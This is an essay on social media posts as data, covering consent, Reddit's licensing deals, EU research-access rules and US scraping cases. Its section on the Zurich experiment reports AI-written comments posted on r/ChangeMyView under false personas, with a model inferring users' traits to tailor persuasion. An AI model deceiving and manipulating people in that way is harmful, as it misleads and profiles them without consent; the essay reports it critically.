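People's survey answers may not match what they do when someone asks for their posts. Someone who says that companies shouldn't train on posts without consent may happily consent when asked, and someone who tells a pollster that she'd share her posts with a university may ignore the email asking for them. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data at low prices* (2025) presented X users with scenarios about sharing their data with university researchers, and found that a marketplace made people more willing to share at low prices. This study also measured what people said they would do, but it suggests that part of the opposition is to having posts taken without permission, and that better terms would win some people over.

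Collectors who don't ask for consent usually say that they can't. In *MurkySky* (2025), a study of news on Bluesky, the researchers explained that getting consent was "not practical" because the data was public and came through a monitoring tool. Those are reasons to think consent unnecessary rather than impractical. Berkane and colleagues, who studied teenagers' posts about AI companions, gave a better reason. Besides the number of people involved, they said that asking would have meant contacting minors about sensitive things they had disclosed. A teenager might well be more upset by a message from a university about a painful post than by being counted in a study.

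A program sending one message a second could write to every account in the Discord dataset in 55 days, if Discord allowed it. Getting replies would be harder, because some of those people left years ago and others ignore messages from strangers. Treating silence as refusal could remove most of a ten-year archive for reasons unrelated to anyone's wishes, while treating it as agreement would be an opt-out rule, not asking first. Bluesky has looked for a way around this problem by letting users state a preference in advance.

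The people who agree will also differ from those who don't. Judging by Yan's account, a Bluesky dataset built on consent would have lost many artists and people who post adult material. A moderation tool developed on the remaining posts could easily misjudge what those people post. Medical researchers have a similar problem because trials enrol only volunteers, and nobody concludes that they should enrol patients without asking. But a drug trial affects the patient's body, while counting the nurse's post has no effect on her that she would notice. The comparison is much more persuasive when researchers publish an archive of someone's messages than when they count posts and then delete the text.

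Perhaps the most serious difficulty, which van Strien's critics ran into, is that a norm of asking binds only people who care what others think of them. Van Strien put his name to his dataset, listed its limits and took it down, and he got death threats, while companies that collect posts quietly heard nothing because nobody knew whom to write to. Some researchers may conclude that it's safer not to publish what they collect, which would leave authors knowing even less about where their posts go. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* therefore calls for legislation to make authors' stated wishes binding on AI developers, and for authors to have the right to sell a licence if their work is worth buying.

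## The case for platforms selling licences

Platforms can already sell licences to their users' posts without involving the authors, which is a problem for authors who would like to sell their own. Anyone who posts on Reddit gives it permission to pass the post to other companies, and since 2024 Reddit has charged Google and OpenAI for access. Platforms argue that selling licences is better for everyone than scraping, because buyers help pay for the service and sign contracts that can protect authors.

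### What authors sign

The author of a post owns the copyright in it. To open an account, she accepts terms that license her posts to the platform, and if that licence is "sublicensable", the platform can give the same permission to others. Google therefore gets its permission from Reddit and doesn't deal with the people who wrote the posts. An author's licence to Reddit is non-exclusive, so she could also sell a licence to her post herself, though she would probably struggle to find a buyer.

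Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, lists the other terms. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, which means Reddit owes her nothing, whatever it earns from the post. It is also perpetual and irrevocable, so she can't withdraw the permission even by deleting the post.

Other platforms take similar licences, but the terms differ. As of 2025, Facebook's terms also let Meta sublicense posts without paying for them, but the licence ended once a post was gone from Meta's systems. LinkedIn's licence also ended when a post was deleted, except for copies other members had shared, and LinkedIn promised to ask before letting anyone else publish a member's posts outside its services. X revised its terms in November 2024 to state explicitly that its licence covers training AI models. Bluesky asked for permission mainly to run, improve and promote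 its service, and said in November 2024 that it did not train generative AI on people's posts.

How the companies use these licences depends mostly on what else they sell. Meta and LinkedIn train their own models on posts. X bans training but exempts Grok, so the ban is hard to see as a protection for authors. Reddit has no leading model of its own, so it sells access to companies that do. Bluesky couldn't charge much for a licence, because anyone can take the same posts from its firehose for free.

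Platforms can also try to widen their terms later. In autumn 2026 Meta proposed terms for business accounts that would have let it "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages associated with an account (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Delays New Business Terms After Outcry Over Potential Web Scraping*, 2026). A newspaper with a Facebook page could thus have ended up licensing its own website to Meta. Critics objected that the terms would apply to every business client and offered no payment (The Free Speech Center, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, 2026). Meta postponed the change, then delayed it indefinitely (Tameez, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, 2026). News publishers could protest loudly enough to stop a clause they disliked, but an individual user can usually only leave the platform.

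### What the money and the contract are for

Platforms say they are expensive to run. Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, and about 130 million people visit it each day. If AI companies use those posts to answer questions and people stop visiting, Reddit can show advertisements to fewer people.

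The argument that platforms need licence revenue to cover their costs is weak for Reddit at present, because it could clearly keep its servers running without selling any licences. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) gives a gross margin of 91.5% for the third quarter of 2026, so the direct costs of providing the service were about $76 million, while advertising brought in $847 million. Moderation is also cheaper for Reddit than it looks, because volunteers do much of it. In Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that each community writes and enforces its own rules.

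The argument is stronger as a forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports that visits to Reddit from search engines fell by an average of more than a million a week in October 2026, and Huffman blamed Google's AI answers. But Huffman told Axios that over 80% of Reddit's income from users comes from its app and from people who log in, so the visitors it is losing bring in much less money than the ones it keeps.

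The stronger argument for selling licences is that their terms can protect users. A company that buys a licence from Reddit can promise to drop deleted posts and not to identify users, and Reddit can sue or cut off its access if it breaks that promise. Someone who scrapes the site has made no such promise. Reddit made this argument when it sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged scraping, saying that licences let it protect users' privacy and their right to delete their posts.

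A company that can get the same posts for free has little reason to accept such duties, and Reddit has been cutting off free access. It blocked most crawlers in July 2024 and the Wayback Machine a year later. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts, in November 2026 and to end its older public API in March 2027.

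Reddit now also wants most readers to log in. Huffman told CNBC that Reddit was "the last platform to provide basically unfettered logged-out access", according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026). The company said it would start testing the change outside the United States before the end of 2026. Reddit told Axios that most unauthorised scraping takes posts that people can read without an account, so a login should stop much of it. But anyone who follows a link from a search engine will still see the linked post, which presumably leaves scrapers a way in. The login will also inconvenience people who only want to read a thread.

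### Under a cent a post

Reddit announced its Google deal in February 2024, on the day it filed to go public. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) puts the deal at $60 million a year for real-time access to posts, and the OpenAI deal that followed a few months later at around $70 million. Reddit itself reports only "other revenue", which it says includes data licensing and which was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025. If these press figures are right, the two deals would account for about $32.5 million of that, so most of it probably comes from licences.

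A year later Reddit's other revenue had risen 35% to $48 million, about 5% of its total revenue of $895 million. Investors had hoped for more, and when Reddit announced no new deals with its results in July 2026, its shares fell 21% in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

These figures give a rough price for a post:

- $48 million a quarter is $192 million a year.
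- The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* gives Reddit more than 25 billion posts, which makes 0.77 cents a post each year.
- With the later count of 27 billion posts and comments, it is 0.71 cents.

This is an upper bound, since other revenue includes more than licences and the latest quarter was also the highest. Over the last four quarters, other revenue was about $166 million, or roughly 0.6 cents per post or comment. If the nurse has written a thousand posts and comments, they bring Reddit at most about $7 a year.

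An average is a crude measure because a careful answer about repairing a boiler, which chatbots may draw on for years, must be worth far more to a buyer than a comment that says "same". But nobody outside the deals knows how much more, and with a flat yearly fee, even Google and Reddit don't need to work it out.

Platforms' licensing deals confirm the guess by supporters of free use that a single post is worth very little. But the deals weaken one of their main arguments, that a training set has too many owners to license. Reddit licensed billions of posts in one contract because the authors had all accepted the same terms beforehand. Licensing by platforms solves the problem of having too many owners by leaving authors out of the negotiation.

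### What authors get

Authors get no share of the licence fees. In 2023 Reddit started a programme that pays some popular contributors, but the payments depend on awards from other users and are unrelated to what AI companies pay. The only other thing authors get is a free place to post, which they had before the deals.

Sharing the money equally wouldn't help users much. Split among Reddit's 130 million daily users, $192 million would come to about $1.50 each a year, and paying it out might cost more than that. Sharing it according to how much each user's posts are used would make more sense, and music offers a precedent. CJR reports that Reddit backs Really Simple Licensing, a standard for charging AI developers, which its designers modelled on the societies that collect fees for music. Those societies pay songwriters, but under the new standard publishers set the terms, so Reddit, rather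 than its users, would take the songwriter's place.

Most people probably object more to the lack of control than to the lack of payment. An author who wouldn't mind helping Google but objects to OpenAI has no way to say so, and she has never seen the contract that decides who gets her posts.

### Whether a deletion reaches the buyer

Reddit's complaint against Anthropic describes a system that notifies licensees when users delete something. If the nurse deletes her post after Google has received it, and Google acts on the notice, the post should disappear from Google's stored copy, later training runs and answers that draw on Reddit directly. This is an advantage over a volunteer archive such as Arctic Shift, which has no comparable control over people who download its files.

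The notice can't undo training that has already happened, and outsiders can't see whether Google or OpenAI deletes what it should. The nurse probably can't enforce a contract she isn't a party to. Reddit could also drop the deletion requirement from its next contract without asking her, because its own permission to use her post outlasts the deletion. Meta's terms would protect her better on paper, because Meta's permission ends when the post is deleted.

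### The quarrel with Google

Reddit was gaining visitors from Google when it signed its licensing deal with the company, so the fee came on top of that traffic. CJR reports that Reddit's readership rose from 132 million to 346 million between August 2023 and April 2024, after a change in Google's search ranking favoured forums. Google has since begun answering many questions on the results page, often with material from Reddit. Its automatic summaries, called AI Overviews, cited Reddit more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025.

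A flat fee stays the same however much Google uses Reddit to answer questions. Reddit therefore wants its next deal to charge by usage, according to The Next Web, and CJR reports that executives had suggested a price that rises as Reddit becomes more important to AI answers. They also want answers to name Reddit as the source and send people there. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes the same choice for the whole web, between unlimited-use licences and charging AI companies each time they fetch a page. Authors might also like charging by use, since Reddit would have to know which posts the buyer had used and could choose to pay the people who wrote them.

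The dispute became public in July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access to its posts for AI. Quartz reported that the 2024 deal was ending soon and that the two companies were discussing a renewal. Google said that its AI tools send substantial traffic across the web. That summer, Huffman told investors, "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit", according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. In October, Reddit warned that its daily visitors could fall by a tenth or more in the fourth quarter, which suggested that many people were content with a summary. Its shares dropped 29% the next day.

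The dispute appears to be unresolved in early December 2026. With its October results, Reddit announced neither a renewal nor a break, and said only that it would keep licensing posts to others. By then Huffman was blunter about Google, and Southern (2026) quotes one of his complaints in the title *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*.

Reddit has 27 billion posts to sell, but its bargaining position is weaker than that suggests because Google, the buyer, also sends it a large share of its visitors. The Next Web reports that a website that uses Google's tool for blocking AI training can lose its place in ordinary search results. Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to let publishers opt out without that penalty, and Google is testing the change there first. If other countries followed, Reddit's threat to walk away from a deal would be much more believable.

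### Other search engines

Reddit is partly responsible for Google's power over it. On 25 June 2024 its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced a new robots.txt file, which from 1 July disallowed all crawling of the site. Google seems to have received a different version. Willison (2024), in *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now*, found one when he fetched the file through a Google testing tool, and the consultancy Merj used the same tool to find that Google could still index the site. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had stopped crawling Reddit. DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant also lost new Reddit conversations, and Mojeek's chief executive described the effect as "killing everything for search but Google".

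SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search results, has made this the centre of an antitrust case. Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity, and on 28 August 2026 SerpApi filed two counterclaims of monopolisation and asked for triple damages. SerpApi has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the evidence that Reddit served two files dates from 2024 and came from people with no part in the lawsuit, so that central fact looks solid.

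Reddit said in 2024 that the block had nothing to do with the Google deal, and that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about using posts for AI. This fits the argument for contracts. A search engine that indexes Reddit can also train on it, and a platform that wants to pass on duties has to refuse companies that won't accept them. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and Reddit sells to OpenAI as well as Google, so SerpApi has to prove more than favouritism.

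Reddit's copyright claims rely on SearchGuard, a system Google uses to tell people from programs, which Google deployed only in January 2025. SerpApi replies that for the six months before that, Reddit shut out every search engine except Google with no copyright protection in place, so its motive must have been commercial. That doesn't quite follow, since Reddit could have wanted contractual promises from crawlers without having any technical lock. SerpApi also points out that Reddit's privacy policy tells users they are directing the company to share their posts publicly and freely, which fits poorly with charging $60 million for the best access.

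Small search engines are harmed whoever wins. A company such as Mojeek can't pay what Google pays, and when contracts are negotiated in private, it can't know what price it would have to meet. A published price, the same for every buyer, would address much of the objection about competition while keeping the duties to authors. Really Simple Licensing is an attempt at one, but no major AI company had committed to it by October 2025.

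A published price also wouldn't help those who can't pay. In a June 2024 notice, Lee promised that organisations such as the Internet Archive could continue crawling Reddit. Fourteen months later, Reddit cut off the Archive's access.

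## The case for separate rules for research

A platform that can charge Google $60 million a year for its posts has little reason to give them away, and most researchers can't pay. Many social scientists therefore want separate rules for research, so that their studies don't depend on a platform's prices or goodwill.

Supporters of separate rules argue mainly that posts provide evidence that is hard to get in other ways. People write about elections, illnesses and jobs while these are on their minds, without a researcher having to ask. For example, Berkane and colleagues found that parents on Reddit raised sexual content as a risk of AI companions in 47% of their relevant posts, compared with 6% for teenagers. Teenagers described getting comfort from these systems in 27% of posts, compared with 5% for parents. Only 139 of the posts came from parenting forums, so the parents' figures are rough,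 but a gap this wide is still useful for doctors and schools to know about.

Posts are also evidence about the platforms, which have a stake in what researchers find. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements. It said their tool broke its privacy rules, although volunteers had installed the tool to share the advertisements they saw. Whether or not Facebook was right, a company shouldn't be the only judge of who may study it.

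Supporters add that university ethics boards review research on people, while AI companies face no such review before they train a model. This is true, but a study that only reads public posts may need little or no review, because American federal rules generally count someone as a research subject only if the researcher interacts with her or obtains private information that identifies her.

### Three closures

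From January 2021, Twitter (now X) let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In 2023 it ended free access and priced its largest plans at $42,000 a month or more. At X's current price, 10 million posts would cost $50,000. Many researchers now leave X out. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Wang, Reiter and colleagues collected posts about machine translation from Reddit, Facebook, Bluesky and Mastodon, noting that X no longer offers free API access.

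Reddit cut off Pushshift in May 2023 and later let it return only as a tool for moderators. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram, on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Zaghouani, Bessghaier and colleagues had used CrowdTangle to gather 252,487 Arabic posts from 51,660 Facebook pages over a decade for *Audience Engagement with Arabic Women's Social Empowerment and Wellbeing* (2026). They write that nobody can now replicate the collection. That may be slightly too strong, since Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle probably holds many of the same posts. But far fewer people can use it.

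The closure of Twitter's API may have reduced published research. In *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues counted 27,453 studies that had used Twitter data since 2006. The number published rose every year until 2023, when it fell by 13%. They expect it to fall further, since many papers published in 2023 must have used tweets collected earlier. The closure may not explain the whole drop, because research on the pandemic was also winding down and databases can be slow to list recent papers.

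In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed researchers about their work on X. Reuters reported that the survey found 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 whose researchers had switched platforms. Researchers who had lost a project were probably more likely to answer, so these figures show that the closure harmed research, but not what share of projects it affected.

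### What replaced them

Meta now offers the Meta Content Library, which academics and some non-profit researchers can apply to use. An outside institution reviews the application, which for Wang and colleagues was CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to sensitive data. Approved researchers can browse posts on a website, but to query them with code they must work inside a closed remote environment.

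In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much such tools leave out. They set up one account on Instagram and one on TikTok, had them scroll through political content, and recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts' browsers, more than 4,000 posts in all. When they looked for the same posts through each platform's official research tool, up to about half were missing, as was much of the information attached to posts. Instagram had sent 236 pieces of data with one post they examined, but only 100 were available through the Content Library's API and 14 on its website.

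Some of the missing posts may not be the platforms' fault. Bekavac and Mayer recorded the Instagram posts between July and November 2024 but searched for them between March and June 2025, when some users had probably deleted theirs. The Content Library also gives posts new identifiers, so the researchers had to match posts indirectly and may have missed a few. Both companies have since changed what they share. But matching errors don't explain the missing data fields, and without those fields a researcher may be unable to tell why the platform showed someone a post.

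Reddit began testing a programme called Reddit for Researchers in 2024. Academics apply, and Reddit decides whom to admit. Wang and colleagues instead used Reddit data under the company's developer terms. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), X gives researchers free data only in the cases that the European Union's Digital Services Act covers.

### What Article 40 requires

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data, so the decision to share it is no longer entirely theirs. The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The Commission can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services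 Act*).

Researchers can get platform data by two routes, which are often confused in papers. One, Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, has been in force since 2023 and covers data that anyone can see on the platform. A researcher applies directly to the platform. She doesn't have to work at a university, but she must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to keep the data secure, and request only what her project needs. The project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. If she qualifies, the platform must give her access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

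The vetted route opens up data that the platform doesn't publish, such as how many people saw a post or why its software recommended it. It works as follows:

1. The researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, applies through an online portal. She meets the conditions above and also promises to publish her results for free.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, assesses the application. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, which for Meta and X means Ireland's. She can also apply through the coordinator in her own country, who makes a first assessment and passes it on.
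3. If the coordinator approves her, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator then decides whether to change the request.

This route is much newer. The EU adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the portal opened that October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). The first decisions were due in late February 2026.

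| | Public data | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Independent researchers at research organisations |
| What they can get | Posts and other data visible on the platform | Data the platform doesn't publish |
| Who decides | The platform | A national coordinator |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | The same, and checking whether platforms' remedies work |
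| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The obvious weakness of the public-data route is that platforms still screen the people who want to study them. Bekavac and Mayer describe unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that refuse projects because they don't exclusively concern systemic risks. Some platforms also ask to see drafts before publication. Vetted access, where a coordinator decides, should be fairer, but researchers must specify data they have never seen. Applying also takes time and legal help. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that researchers often need data to win a grant and need a grant to pay for getting data.

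### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and partly over its advertising archive and paid check marks. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X then agreed to a plan that requires it to screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers public data for free, and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape it.

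X has six months from 16 July 2026 to make the changes, so the deadline had not yet passed in early December. An outside auditor will then check them. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, judged the plan insufficient as a whole, mainly because of the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points.

The Commission also told Meta and TikTok in October 2025 that it had provisionally found their procedures for researchers too burdensome. It has not announced a final decision on Meta's procedures. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta binding, but its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes changes to how people report illegal content and appeal against moderation, and doesn't mention researchers.

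Reddit became a very large platform on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation matters for research on text posts because Reddit plans to close its older API two months after that deadline. Reddit will have to give researchers another way to get data, at least for research on risks in the EU.

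For now, a researcher whom a platform turns away may have to wait for the Commission to act because, as Peers notes, the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the Act. An investigation that takes two years would end too late to help a study of an election campaign.

### Whether any researcher may download posts

Some researchers think the Act gives a much broader permission. Rinaldi and colleagues, who built the collection of Italian forum messages, write that under it "researchers can download publicly available data from web platforms" for research purposes, but Article 40 does not say this.

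The data-access duty in the EU's Digital Services Act would not have covered the researchers who took messages from independent forums and from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. The duty binds only very large platforms, and an Italian-language forum would need users equal to about three quarters of Italy's population to qualify. It also concerns research on systemic risks, whereas the researchers' stated aims were to study Italian, preserve forums that might disappear, and supply text for training language models. Even where the duty applies, it requires platforms to provide data to people who qualify, which is different from allowing researchers to take the data themselves and pass it on.

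The claim is closer to the truth for a researcher who studies election disinformation on X, since X has agreed to let eligible researchers scrape. Rinaldi and colleagues may still have been entitled to collect the messages, but only under the research provisions of European copyright and data protection law.

### What researchers do in practice

Many researchers don't use the official routes, particularly for Reddit. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, downloaded 22.4 million posts and comments from 26 education communities through Arctic Shift, the volunteer archive, and kept the roughly 253,000 about generative AI.

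Berkane and colleagues used the same archive, Arctic Shift, and acknowledge that it passes on Reddit's content without a licence and that Reddit's terms still apply. Their defence is that the research is academic and non-commercial. That may be a good moral argument, but Reddit hasn't agreed to it.

An ethics board approved the study, although the researchers hadn't asked the people who wrote the posts for consent. To protect those people, the researchers released only identifiers, kept the text on their institution's computers and paraphrased every example so that nobody could find the original with a search engine. They also withheld the labels that their language model had given each post, because a list linking teenagers' posts to emotional disclosures would make it easier to profile the teenagers.

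These steps help, but less than they appear to. Anyone can look up the identifiers in Arctic Shift and get the text of any post it still holds, including posts that users have since deleted from Reddit. Berkane and colleagues also publish their code and codebook, and report that labelling all 1,628 posts cost $9.46, so a stranger could recreate roughly what they withheld for about ten dollars. Withholding text worked better when a platform controlled the only practical way to retrieve it.

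Other groups control access by contract. Zaghouani and colleagues, whose university ethics board exempted their study from full review, concede that public posts are not the same as posts whose authors consented. They removed names and contact details, and they will share the text only with academics who sign an agreement not to identify anyone and who have ethics approval or a waiver. Wang and colleagues released no posts or usernames. This protects authors best, but other researchers cannot check the labels against the posts. Such checks matter because the model that sorted Facebook posts by community was right only 73% of the time.

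### When research data trains models

Critics object that a special rule for research would give AI developers a way around the rules that apply to them. A university could collect posts under a research exemption and publish them, and a company could then train on them. The worry is reasonable, since Rinaldi and colleagues intend their dataset of forum messages for both research and AI training. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest using the posts in their dataset to develop safety filters for Arabic models, although their agreement limits access to non-commercial academic work.

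The simplest answer is to regulate how researchers release posts and give them more freedom to collect them. A closed environment like Meta's makes it very hard to extract enough text to train a model, but it also makes it hard to combine data from several platforms, use one's own software or let a critic rerun the analysis. Someone worried about AI training on their posts might welcome many of the restrictions that Bekavac and Mayer criticise. A signed agreement is a reasonable compromise for a few thousand posts about a sensitive subject, though it binds only the people who sign it.

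A complete ban on training would hurt research too. To measure whether posts were positive or negative, Wang and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on about 200 million tweets. A rule that let researchers analyse posts but not train on them would have prohibited that classifier. It would make more sense for the rules to distinguish small models that label text from commercial models that write it, even if some cases fall in between.

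### The Zurich experiment

Researchers can also wrong people without publishing any data. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran a secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. To test how persuasive language models are, the team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members. The accounts' false identities included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

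For some replies, another model first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the comment could appeal to them. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The team told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

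A university ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand and called this part exceptionally challenging. It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action.

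Article 40 gives researchers access to data but wouldn't have allowed them to post anything, so the experiment is a poor argument against letting researchers read posts. It gives much better grounds for not relying on ethics boards, since the board that reviewed it saw the problem and couldn't stop it. A rule that exempts researchers because someone reviews their work should at least make the reviewers' conditions binding.

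Letting platforms decide wouldn't solve the problem either. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether it could change the mood of their posts. The 2014 paper reporting the results treated the users' acceptance of Facebook's terms as informed consent.

One part of the Zurich experiment, guessing personal details from someone's post history, resembles ordinary research on posts. Yüce and colleagues did a milder version of this when they gave a language model up to five posts or comments by each of 109,581 Reddit users and asked whether the writer was a teacher or a student. They wanted to count how often the two groups talk to each other, and they contacted nobody. But the model's answers matched those of two human checkers only 57% and 63% of the time, so a dataset that attached those answers to usernames would describe many people wrongly. Rules that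 cover only how researchers obtain posts would not cover what researchers infer about the people who wrote them.

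## Do platform terms and US law bind those who collect posts?

Anyone who opens a Reddit account accepts Reddit's terms. The Zurich team posted through accounts, so Reddit had a contract to rely on when it threatened legal action. The terms are harder to enforce against many collectors, because someone who copies public pages without logging in, or downloads a monthly file from Arctic Shift, may never have agreed to them.

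US law offers three main ways to challenge the collection of posts. A platform can sue for breach of contract. The copyright owner, usually the post's author, can sue for infringement. Under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, anyone injured when someone bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted work can also sue. Most lawsuits over posts have come from platforms, which have money at stake but usually don't own the copyright in the posts.

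### Who has agreed to the terms

American courts generally enforce terms that someone accepted by ticking a box or creating an account, but they are less likely to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page. Platform terms therefore most clearly bind collectors who use the official API, because developers accept the terms to get access.

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were about to quit. In November 2022, Edward Chen, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had accepted when it used LinkedIn for its own business. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

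In January 2024, by contrast, Judge Chen ruled against Meta in Meta v. Bright Data. Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta couldn't show that Bright Data had scraped anything while logged in. Chen decided that Meta's terms did not forbid copying public pages while logged out, and Meta dropped the case soon afterwards. According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi*, staying logged out became a standard defence in the scraping industry.

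Chen was interpreting Meta's wording, so another platform could write broader terms. It could also require people to log in, as Reddit plans to do for most reading. That would make scraping harder and help Reddit in court, because anyone who scrapes while logged in has accepted the terms.

Contract claims are weakest against people who get posts secondhand. A student can download Reddit comments from a torrent without accessing Reddit's servers. If she has an account, Reddit could argue that its user agreement covers the comments wherever she found them. If she doesn't, Reddit would struggle to identify any contract with her.

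### When copyright law overrides a contract

A collector who clearly accepted the terms may still have a defence called preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law that duplicates or obstructs it. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contracts mostly come under state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claimed right is equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to control copying.

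A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. For example, a ban on copying posts closely resembles copyright, but a limit of one request a second concerns the use of the platform's computers, which copyright does not cover.

Skadden (2024), a law firm, describes a split among the federal appeals courts over whether a promise is itself an extra element that separates a contract claim from a copyright claim. Some reason that a contract binds only the people who made it, while copyright binds everyone, so the two can't be equivalent. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a narrower view in 2022, in a case that the lyrics site Genius brought against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that its terms of service added nothing to a copyright claim. Reddit is in much the same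 position because it doesn't own most of its posts.

Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data in May 2024. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, explains that he asked whether enforcing X's terms would undercut federal copyright policy, a test called conflict preemption. This let him avoid a line of decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that had rejected section 301 defences to contract claims. He took the test from a Second Circuit case between the rappers 50 Cent and Rick Ross.

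Alsup thought X's terms conflicted with copyright law in several ways. Authors own their posts, but the terms would let X forbid copying that an author might welcome. They would also let X charge for copying that fair use makes free, and would restrict things nobody can own, such as likes, usernames and short comments. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Alsup also relied on the Ninth Circuit's warning in the hiQ case that letting platforms decide who may collect public data risks "information monopolies".

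A commentary on JD Supra questions the point about likes and usernames. If copyright doesn't cover them, it isn't obvious why copyright law should stop a contract from doing so. The best answer is probably that Congress deliberately left such material free to use, but that would cast doubt on many ordinary contracts about data. Alsup's point about authors seems stronger. If the nurse would be happy for a university to keep her post about the vending machine, it is odd that X could stop the university by relying on a right that belongs to her.

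X also lost a contract claim against researchers. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped tweets for reports on hate speech, and blamed the reports for the loss of advertisers. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. The decision protects what researchers publish more than how they collect posts, so it does not amount to permission to scrape.

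### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's complaint against Anthropic, which it filed in a San Francisco state court, says little about copying as such. It makes five claims under California law:

- Breach of contract, because Anthropic scraped posts for commercial use against the user agreement.
- Unjust enrichment, because it profited from access it had no right to.
- Trespass to chattels, an old claim about interfering with someone's movable property, here Reddit's servers.
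- Interference with contract, because the scraping undermined Reddit's privacy promises to its users.
- Unfair competition, partly because Anthropic allegedly said that it honoured robots.txt while ignoring it.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in an order signed on 28 March 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's posts are the kind of material that copyright covers, but found that every claim included an element beyond those of a copyright claim. For the contract claim, it was the agreement's limits on methods of access. For the interference claim, it was the privacy of Reddit's users, which she considered unrelated to rights such as reproduction and distribution, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern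 District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

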